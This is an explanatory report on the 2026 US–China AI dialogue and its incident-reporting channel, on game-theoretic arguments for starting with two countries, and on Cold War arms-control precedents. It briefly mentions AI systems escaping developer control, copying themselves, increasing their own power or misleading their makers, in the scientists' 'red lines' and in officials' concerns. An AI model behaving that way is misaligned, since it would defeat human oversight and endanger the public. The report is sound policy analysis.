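# From US–China AI talks to wider international cooperation on AI safety and regulation

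## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) safety is governments' effort to agree on common measures against the dangers of advanced AI systems. Most AI law is national or, in the European Union, regional, but some of the dangers cross borders. A group in one country can use a model built by a company in another to attack hospitals in a third, and a system that escapes its developer's control can spread over networks anywhere. The United States and China matter more than other countries to this effort because their companies build most of the strongest models. In September 2026 the two governments set up talks on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Whether other countries could one day join such an arrangement depends partly on what it contains, and the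 written part is a few sentences long.

### Some terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. One example is Mythos, which the American company Anthropic released in April 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks heightened concern in Washington and Beijing.

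Diplomats call an agreement *bilateral* if it has two parties, *minilateral* if it joins a small chosen group, such as the seven governments of the G7, and *multilateral* if it joins many countries under common rules, as most United Nations conventions do. A *confidence-building measure* is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what a state may build. The planned channel for AI incidents is one such measure.

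Nothing that Washington and Beijing have published about their AI talks has the form of a treaty. A treaty is a written agreement under international law. It binds the government that signs it and later ones until the state withdraws, and a breach gives the other party a legal claim. A political pledge depends on the leaders who gave it, and a successor can drop it with no penalty except damage to reputation. Pledges are quicker to make, since an American president can give one without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs.

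### Geneva in 2024, and the gap after it

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, while Joe Biden was president, and never held a second round of that dialogue. The meeting followed from an understanding the two foreign ministers reached on 26 April, according to *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*, a report in World Journal, a Chinese-language American newspaper. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, and the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side.

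Part of the reason is probably that the two sides came with different concerns. In their accounts of the day, American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, which suggests that they had not agreed on what the talks were for. When Biden left office in January 2025, so did the officials who had run the American side. Competition also intensified. World Journal describes the United States as anxious to protect its lead in the best models and China as trying to catch up and overtake it, partly through state support and open-source development. The leaders did reach one understanding in this period, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

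Unofficial contact continued in *track two talks*, where experts and former officials from rival countries meet without authority to commit their governments, so they can try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not. R. David Edelman has taken part for seven years in one American–Chinese series on AI and national security. In an interview for Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he and Ryan Hass discussed the value of continuing such talks during periods of rivalry, both countries' concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks, and the prospects for new government talks.

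The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, has produced more definite written results. Participants at its March 2024 meeting in Beijing signed a list of "red lines" for AI systems. Under these, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do these things.

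Several of those subjects came up again in the official talks. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, named uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The officials also had the example of Mythos, so the overlap does not prove that the scientists influenced them. But when the governments resumed talks, experts from both countries had already agreed on a description of some of the dangers. No comparable work had settled how two rival governments would report such dangers to each other.

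### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Government talks on AI returned to the agenda under Donald Trump. He and Xi listed AI as a promising field for cooperation when they met in Busan in 2025, and Trump made a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). During the visit, the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). Chinese officials have since presented the AI talks as part of that relationship.

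On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Bessent described a narrower purpose in remarks quoted by World Journal, where he spoke of the "two AI superpowers" starting to talk and of best practices to keep the most advanced models from non-state actors.

Little followed for four months. In July Chow found that the governments had announced few details. He also reported that former American officials were arguing for talks of almost any kind. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable. That is a reason to attend meetings but a weak reason to make commitments, and a government that came mainly to learn about its rival would gain less from talks that included many other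 countries. Later that month Reuters reported a plan for the first official AI dialogue under Trump, according to Asia Times (2026). On 7 September, when asked about reports of talks within weeks, the Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning still confirmed only that the two sides were in contact about AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

### The Washington summit of September 2026

The talks began as part of a trade negotiation. Chinese and American economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and China's commerce ministry reported the results on 28 September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the ministry announced that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, would set up an AI dialogue under the existing trade mechanism. The two men had already held its first session.

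A vice premier and a Treasury secretary have easier access to their leaders than the officials who met in Geneva in 2024, and the trade mechanism gives them regular reasons to meet. This arrangement may also make the AI talks depend on the trade relationship, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced what would happen to the dialogue if the truce lapsed.

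Before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. Xi, by contrast, spoke of keeping AI development under human control, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports.

Each government then published its own list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the fact sheet's clauses on AI. China's list has eight points, and the seventh deals with AI. Xinhua published the list in English as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and CCTV News published it in Chinese as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

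| Clause | American text (Tulsa Today) | Chinese text (Xinhua, CCTV News) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" in place of "artificial intelligence" | No such clause; "AI" throughout |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" the China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
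| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents"; the Chinese-language version lacks the word "bilateral" |

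The texts match closely in substance, and the clearest disagreement is over what to call the technology. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, while researchers have long reserved the word for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording". Chinese officials kept using their own term. Since both governments mean the same technology, the two names probably do not change what the dialogue covers, but they would be a practical nuisance in any joint document, especially one that third countries had to sign.

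The missing word "bilateral" is weak evidence that the channel is open to other countries. The Chinese version still refers to the parties as "the two sides", and Xinhua's translators evidently understood the channel to be between them. Neither text provides for other countries to take part.

Both texts use the word "next", which is consistent with the Chinese commerce ministry's account of a first session in September, although some press reports described the November talks as the first. China's list ends with a paragraph, separate from the AI clause, in which the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

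### What the September texts leave open

Both governments promised to set up an incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at once that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The AI clauses do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or limit what either country's companies may build. They also do not mention verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it.

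In early October, the Chinese side made known some of what it wanted from the November talks through Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of China's state broadcaster. The account cited people involved in the negotiations on three possible directions, which World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* summarises. The first was to agree on a common scale of AI risks, including which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The account argued that the two sides could not begin to coordinate while they defined a major risk differently. The second was to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what information it must share. The third was to place AI governance within wider exchanges between the two countries, with China taking a full part and more countries having a voice.

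That list mainly shows how much remained unsettled. If Chinese negotiators were still proposing in October to define a major risk and set a reporting deadline, the September agreement had done neither. Washington had not published its own agenda by then.

Chinese officials have also said under their own names that they want wider participation. On 28 September, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations at the centre. On 23 October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, urged the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Neither aim is in the text that Beijing published after the summit, so both remain Chinese positions that Washington has not accepted in writing.

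### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the speech. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

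The part about testing goes beyond the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. It came from one government's representative, who presented it in prepared remarks as an expectation. Still, it is the most concrete technical work that either side has publicly proposed for the dialogue, and companies and testing institutes in other countries also do such testing.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of Pacific-rim economies. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes an hour-long conversation, warm in tone, against a background of new American limits on advanced AI chips. On AI the public knows the result only through American accounts, and these do not quite agree:

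- Trump told the broadcaster NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that having guardrails was good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.
- Fox News reported him as saying that both leaders want regulations, as Bloomberg relates in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.
- Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, in remarks that Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

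Of these, only Bessent's version is specific enough to check against later conduct, and it concerns weapons and military operations. "Guardrails" could mean a domestic law, a testing standard or a general attitude of care. "Regulations" is hard to reconcile with Trump's own opposition, on the same trip, to "any form of globalist regulation", unless he meant national rules.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. An oral understanding between two leaders may still influence what their governments do. But other countries cannot join an agreement whose wording nobody has published, and officials from either government can later describe it however they like.

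### Did the officials meet in November?

The September texts promised another exchange, but it is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was meant to be it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) read the American wording as probably referring to the leaders' meeting, and Bessent announced on 10 November that the leaders would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. On that reading, Washington could count 19 November as the promised exchange.

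Chinese sources suggest a separate meeting of officials. The commerce ministry had described a dialogue under He and Bessent that would convene again before the end of November. On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on the talks' next topics, still included a note that the next dialogue was set for November. This is slight evidence, since an editor may simply have repeated the September wording. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and that their teams had been working out the agenda and list of participants online and in person. The report names no official who confirmed the date, and no second source has been found.

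As of 25 November 2026, there was no public record that the officials had held a session on AI since September, and neither government had announced that the incident channel was open. A recent session might not have been announced yet. The two governments' new Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, and the Chinese announcement of that meeting cited by Ng is dated 19 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

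## Why start with two countries instead of many?

*Sequencing* is the choice of which countries and subjects come first when governments build an agreement in stages. The United States and China have begun bilaterally, with subjects, such as incident reports, that restrict neither country's industry. One reason for this order is that the two countries hold most AI capability, so rules that both kept would cover most of what there is to govern. Another comes from theories about why small groups of states can keep agreements that large groups cannot.

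### How much of the world's AI is in two countries

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute (the computing power of specialised AI chips) has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates these shares from customs records and production data. Together they come to about 82%, less than the 90% that commentators often quote. The 90% figure comes from Epoch AI's earlier count of large chip clusters, in which the United States had about three-quarters of the performance and China 15% in May 2025. The methods differ, so the lower figure does not mean that the two countries' combined share has fallen.

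China's share is harder to estimate because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon, since Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

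The two countries are much closer in the models they make. American companies released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index (The Next Web, 2026). In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% (Stanford HAI, *Inside the AI Index*, 2026). Other countries hardly appear at the frontier. The United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Dror Poleg based on Epoch's database of notable models up to August 2026.

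The United States and China would still need Taiwan's cooperation for any rule about chip production. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and the US government could regulate much of it through domestic law.

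The concentration will probably last for some years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15% of global compute, Europe around 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States around 11%. That leaves about 69% for the United States, so the two countries would together still hold more than four-fifths. These scenario assumptions cover only hardware. Once someone publishes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), people can run it in any country with enough chips. The two governments could therefore control how companies train and test the strongest models much more fully than how people use them.

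### Small groups and free riders

The theory begins with the economist Mancur Olson, whose dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) disputes the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. If many people benefit from a result, each of them gets the benefit whether or not he helps, and no one person's help is enough to secure it. Economists call such a result a *public good*, and they call taking the benefit without contributing *free riding*. Small groups do better because they can use *selective incentives*, which reward or penalize individual members according to what each contributes. The largest members usually make most of the contributions while the small ones enjoy the result, which Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small".

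A lower risk of AI disasters is largely a public good in this sense. If the United States and China prevented an AI system from spreading out of control across the world's networks, Portugal would be safer too, whether or not it had helped.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) analysed how large a group must be to gain from cooperating. He imagined many identical actors, each of whom either accepts a restraint or does not. Whatever the others do, each actor is better off without the restraint, but each also benefits as more of the others accept it. This is a *prisoner's dilemma* with many players. Schelling defined *k* as the smallest number of actors who, if they all accept the restraint and nobody else does, end up better off than if nobody had accepted it. Groups smaller than *k* lose by cooperating, while larger groups and those of exactly *k*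 gain, although the outsiders gain more.

The size of *k* depends on the problem, as Schelling's two maritime examples show. If shipowners want a lighthouse, *k* of them can split the cost and come out ahead however many other ships use the light. If whalers want to ration their catch, success depends on how many stay outside the ration, because enough unrestrained whalers will ruin any restrained group. AI agreements can resemble either case. Methods for testing models are like the lighthouse, because a few countries can pay for them and benefit even if everyone else copies them. A limit on dangerous training is like the whaling ration, but AI development is so concentrated in the United States and China that few developers are left outside the limit once both countries have accepted it.

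Schelling also found that a first coalition can be "too large". Once its members have firmly committed, the remaining actors already receive much of the benefit, and there may be no group among them that would still gain by accepting the restraint too. The firm commitment also prevents the coalition from threatening to break up if the others do not join. A successful AI deal between the two powers could therefore weaken other governments' reasons to join it.

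Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, added the problem of enforcement. No court can force a sovereign state to keep a treaty, so a lasting agreement has to be *self-enforcing*: no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A chapter on environmental agreements from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture organisation, works through one of his models with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's net benefit is

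*wQ − cq²/2*

where *Q* is the total amount of pollution that all ten remove, *q* is the country's own part of it, and *w* and *c* set the size of benefits and costs. The members of the agreement choose the amounts that are best for them jointly, while each outsider does what is best for itself alone.

With *w* at 10 and *c* at 0.25, each country earns 3,800 if nobody cooperates. If three countries form an agreement, they earn 4,600 each and the seven outsiders earn 6,200 each. A fourth member would earn 5,600, which is less than the 6,200 it gets by staying out, so the agreement stops growing at three. Full cooperation would give every country 20,000, so the three-country agreement secures only about 12% of the total possible gain.

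Barrett (1994) found with two different models that agreements can do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1999), *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but how small depends on the problem. Three countries may be too many for some problems, while 200 may be few enough for others. According to the FAO chapter, when many countries share a problem, most of them will sign only if full cooperation would bring little more than no cooperation. The case for starting with a small group is therefore strongest where the gains from full cooperation are large, because a wide agreement is then least likely to hold, but how large those gains are for AI is unknown.

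Other economists are more hopeful about large agreements. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* contrasts the "small stable coalitions" of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco with the "grand stable coalition" of Chander and Tulkens, a treaty among all the countries concerned. This treaty has what game theorists call a core property, meaning that no group of countries could do better by leaving and making its own arrangement. Whether a large agreement holds depends a lot on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. In Barrett's model, the remaining members carry on with slightly less effort, so a country loses little by leaving. If it expected all cooperation to collapse, it would have a much stronger reason to stay.

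### Strict rules first, more members later

Even where a large agreement is possible, starting small can also lead to stricter limits. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) makes this argument, and *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) gives a simplified version. In it, eleven countries, ranked from the most to the least willing to cut pollution, vote on a single limit for everyone. The majority settles on the limit that the middle country prefers. If all eleven vote, that is the sixth country's choice. If only the five most willing countries form the agreement, it is the third country's choice, which is much stricter. The five can then admit the others one by one, as each becomes ready to accept the strict limit.

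This is a good argument for starting with the countries that want the strictest rules, but the AI dialogue did not start that way. The United States and China are in the talks because of their chips and models, and neither is known for wanting the strictest AI rules. If they are less willing to accept strict rules than, say, the members of the European Union, the early rules will be loose, and later members would inherit a low standard.

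In his reply, Gilligan goes further and denies that an agreement with more members must demand less of each. He argues that this supposed trade-off between breadth and depth comes from assuming that all members have to obey an identical rule. In his model, one country proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member and offers the others just enough to make them sign and comply. One example has five countries, four of which would each like to emit 1 unit of pollution, while the fifth would like to emit 2.

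| Emissions under the treaty | All five countries join | The fifth country stays out |
|---|---|---|
| The country that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other willing countries | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| The reluctant fifth country | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Leaving out the reluctant fifth country weakens the treaty, even for most of the remaining countries. Its cut, though proportionally small, benefits the others, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts in return.

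The result depends on an assumption in Gilligan's model, which he calls a limitation, that no treaty takes effect until every invited country accepts. A country that refuses therefore only prolongs the talks. The fifth country would do better outside a treaty among the other four. Real treaties usually take effect without everyone, so a reluctant country can wait for the others to act. Gilligan has shown that admitting reluctant countries need not weaken the rules, but his model does not cover how to get them to join.

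His distinction is useful for AI because some possible rules could vary between countries and others could not. A duty to test models before release could be more demanding for countries with frontier developers than for those without them. A common scale of AI risks, which Chinese state media proposed in October as a subject for the talks, is useful only if everyone uses the same one. Gilligan expects agreements that require uniform rules to become shallower as more countries join, so it might make sense for two governments to draft a scale before others join.

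AI is unusual in that two countries, the United States and China, have about 80% of the world's AI compute. By comparison, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer came into force in 1989 with twenty-nine states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main chemicals.

Adding members may cause problems later even if it causes none at first. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, raises the possibility that an organisation becomes less effective as it gains members, and examines this in trade bodies that decide by consensus. If the United States and China ever admit other countries to their talks, they will have to decide whether to give them a veto.

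### A worked example

An invented example with round numbers shows how these arguments fit together. It combines Olson's public good with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London) does in a much more general model.

In this example, two large countries each cause 40 units of AI risk and ten small countries each cause 2, for a total of 100. A country can remove its own risk, which lowers its payoff by 1 per unit. Each unit that any country removes raises the payoff of every large country by 0.6 and every small country by 0.05. In the table, a country that "complies" removes all of its own risk.

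| Who complies | Result for each large country | Result for each small country |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| One large country | −16 if it complies, 24 if it does not | 2 |
| Both large countries | 8 | 4 |
| The ten small countries | 12 | −1 |
| One large country and the ten small ones | −4 if it complies, 36 if it does not | 1 |
| All twelve | 20 | 3 |
| All except one small country | 18.8 | 2.9 inside, 4.9 outside |

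A large country that acts alone contributes 40 units and gets back 24 (0.6 per unit), so it loses 16. If both countries comply, each contributes 40 and gets back 48, a gain of 8. But each country is tempted to cheat, because if it cheats while its partner complies, it gets 24 without contributing anything. In a single round, both would cheat.

Now suppose the rounds never end, and both countries stop complying for good once either has cheated. Let *d* be the weight a country gives to the next round compared with the present one. Complying forever is worth 8 + 8*d* + 8*d*² and so on, which adds up to 8/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 24 once and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good as cheating if 8/(1 − *d*) is at least 24, which requires *d* to be at least two-thirds. If both governments give the future that much weight, they can keep their agreement without a court to enforce it.

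The ten small countries cannot do the same. If they all comply and the large ones do not, each gives up 2 and gets back 1. Repeating the game does not help, because a country that cheats has no gain from cooperation to lose. A deal between the large countries does not solve the problem either, because each small country then gets 4 without doing anything and would get only 3 if all ten joined. If every other country complies, a small country gets 3 by joining and 4.9 by staying out. The table illustrates both Schelling's overlarge first coalition and Olson's exploitation of the great by the small.

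The large countries do have a reason to want the others to join. When one small country complies, its 2 units are worth 1.2 to each large country, or 2.4 to the two together, while the small country is 1.9 worse off. Any reward between 1.9 and 2.4 leaves all three better off. The reward could be access to testing tools, chips or early warnings that only members receive. On these numbers, the agreement grows from two countries to twelve only if the two large ones reward the others for joining.

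The example does not prove that an agreement among twelve countries is inherently more fragile. If every country believed that one breach would end all cooperation, the large countries would need to weight the next round at only 0.44 and the small ones at 0.39, because they would have more to lose. But nobody would believe that threat, because to punish one small country for its 2 units, each large country would have to give up 18.8 a round over a loss of 1.2. The threat is credible between the two large countries, because a country loses 16 in every round that it keeps complying after its partner has stopped. An agreement between two is therefore easier to enforce. It is also easier to negotiate, which the example leaves out, because two countries have only one relationship to manage, compared with sixty-six among twelve.

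Several other omissions favour the sceptics:

- **Detection.** The example assumes that each country notices cheating at once. If cheating went unnoticed for one extra round, the cheat would collect 24 twice and the required weight would rise from 0.67 to about 0.82.
- **The race.** Many people in both capitals believe that the country with the best AI will gain a lasting advantage. If one round of cheating brought a lead worth another 16, the required weight would be 0.8. If the lead were permanent, stopping cooperation afterwards would be a feeble punishment.
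- **Unequal partners.** The two large countries in the example are the same size. If the 80 units were split 50 to 30, the ratio of American to Chinese notable models in 2025, the larger country would lose 2 a round by joining and the smaller would gain 18. The larger one would want something in return, and talks under a trade mechanism, like those between Bessent and He, are one place to arrange it.
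- **Single disasters.** Risks do not always add up. One group with one stolen model might do as much harm as a whole national industry, in which case leaving out the small countries would be much more dangerous than their 20 units suggest.

I would not read the particular thresholds as estimates of anything.

### Objections to the order

Rules that two governments write may suit only those two. The United States and China both have frontier developers that could report incidents. Most countries have only users, who need warnings about models built abroad, and a reporting system designed around developers might never send them any. Gilligan's model partly addresses this problem, because an agreement can give its members different duties and a later member need not take on the original ones unchanged. The September texts are also so short that they have fixed very little, but this advantage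 will shrink as the two sides settle definitions and deadlines. Newcomers will have to accept each of these or ask to reopen it, so it matters whether the drafters leave room for others while the details are still undecided.

A second worry is that starting with two countries could cause delay. The Geneva talks stopped after one round, and the present dialogue could stall if the trade truce lapses. If other governments wait for the two powers and the powers then fall out, everyone will have lost time. However, the September texts do not oblige anyone to wait, and a small group can benefit from lighthouse-type work, such as developing tests, whatever Washington and Beijing do. In the worked example, though, small countries that accept burdensome restraints alone end up worse off, so their efforts could not replace a failed deal between the large ones. Delay is therefore most dangerous for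 the measures that most need both powers, and starting with a wider group would not remove that danger.

Rivals may also be the worst pair to start with. They trust each other least, have the most to gain from cheating, and will find verification hardest to accept. A group of allies could probably agree sooner. But an agreement that leaves out either power leaves out a large part of the problem. In the example, one large country loses 4 a round even when all ten small ones join it, unless they pay some of its costs. Rivalry also makes some kinds of contact more valuable, because an American official is much more likely to mistake an AI accident for an attack if the AI is Chinese than if it is British.

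Choosing an easier subject can partly make up for having a difficult partner. Schelling distinguished problems that need enforcement from those where a better arrangement lasts without it once everyone expects it. An incident channel is closer to the second type than a limit on training would be, because a warning requires little sacrifice and both sides benefit from avoiding a misunderstanding. Each government would still be tempted to hide an embarrassing failure. Because the channel requires so little sacrifice, its success would be only weak evidence that the two could agree on measures that require much more.

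## Have talks between two rivals grown into wider agreements before?

Since 1963, rival powers have several times made agreements, mostly on weapons and the environment, that many other countries then joined or copied. Other agreements stayed between the two rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their nuclear arsenals by treaty for half a century without bringing in Britain, France or China. In each case that did spread, other governments were already working on the subject when the rivals reached agreement, so the successes are weaker evidence for starting with two countries than they appear.

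### The 1963 hotline

The closest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, an idea that came out of wider talks. In 1962, both governments proposed better links between heads of government, and with the UN Secretary-General, in an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. These proposals were small parts of plans for general disarmament. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States suggested taking up such measures separately, and the two countries' representatives to the committee signed the hotline agreement about six months later.

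The American negotiators deliberately left "emergency" loosely defined, arguing in a working paper that it was neither necessary nor desirable to specify in advance every situation in which a government might use the hotline. The September 2026 texts on AI do not define an incident either, and experience with the hotline suggests that a channel can be useful without a full definition. But leaders usually know when they are in a military crisis, whereas the developer may be the only one to know that an AI model has escaped its control. Someone then has to decide whether the event is serious enough to report.

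The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline almost two dozen times during the Six-Day War of 1967, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Other countries set up their own. France signed an agreement for a line to Moscow in 1966 and Britain followed in 1967, China opened lines with Russia and the United States in 1998, and India and Pakistan agreed on one in 2004. No other country joined the original agreement, so hotlines spread one pair of countries at a time. Separate lines work when the main danger is a misunderstanding between two governments. They would work less well if an AI system were spreading over networks in forty countries, because they would not guarantee that all forty received the same warning. Governments did not adopt a general treaty on notifying each other of nuclear accidents until 1986, after Chernobyl.

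### The test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They negotiated it in ten days, after eight years of unsuccessful talks. Those talks had begun in 1955 in a five-country UN subcommittee, and the UN General Assembly had passed a dozen resolutions on the subject, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

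Inspections were the main obstacle to a nuclear test ban. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, Moscow offered at most two or three, while Washington wanted more. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew even that offer and proposed to ban only the tests that other countries could detect without inspections. He had rejected a similar American and British proposal in 1961. The negotiators therefore left out underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil.

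The treaty was open to all states, and 124 had joined by its fortieth anniversary. Countries without nuclear weapons had little to give up, and they benefited from reduced radioactive fallout. But they gained little control over the treaty, because any amendment needs the consent of all three founders as well as a majority of the parties. In 1988 Mexico, Indonesia and four other countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests. When the parties met to discuss this in 1991, the United States made clear it would block the change. Countries that might later join an AI agreement have good reason to check for a similar veto before they sign.

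France and China stayed out of the treaty, and France tested above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty's founders continued testing underground, and Kennedy had won his military chiefs' support partly by promising them an aggressive underground programme. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. Kimball and Boese add that the end of visible fallout reduced public pressure for a full ban. Governments completed a comprehensive treaty only in 1996, and it is still not in force. A modest first agreement on AI could likewise reduce public pressure for a fuller one if it dealt with only the most alarming incidents.

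### Matching drafts for the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best-documented case of two rivals writing a text that other governments then changed. Under its main terms, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them, and other states promise not to acquire them. According to *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025), each superpower began with its own policy against such transfers, but by about 1960 both policies were weakening. The Soviet Union had promised to help China acquire the bomb. The United States was considering a shared NATO nuclear force, which it had to abandon before the two countries could draft a treaty.

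On 24 August 1967 the two powers presented identical drafts to the eighteen-nation committee. They left the article on inspections blank because they disagreed about whether Western European countries could keep their own inspection system. In June, N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Agreement On Draft* had reported the hope that other delegations could settle the rest of the draft while the two powers worked on the missing clause.

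The committee gave those delegations real influence. Washington and Moscow had formed it by adding eight neutral and non-aligned countries to a deadlocked group of ten from NATO and the Warsaw Pact, as the Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* explains. National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) traces several changes to its members and to American allies:

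- Mexico first proposed a separate article on nuclear disarmament, which became Article VI.
- Italy and West Germany wanted a time limit, and Washington accepted twenty-five years in place of unlimited duration.
- Western European countries could meet the inspection requirement as a group through an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The treaty also protected access to peaceful nuclear technology. Other governments also put pressure on the two powers. In December 1967 the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov told American officials that the non-nuclear countries were ganging up on both of them and they had only a month or two to agree. The Soviet Union accepted the American inspection clause in January 1968. The General Assembly commended the treaty in June with 95 votes in favour, and it opened for signature on 1 July, less than eleven months after the first joint draft.

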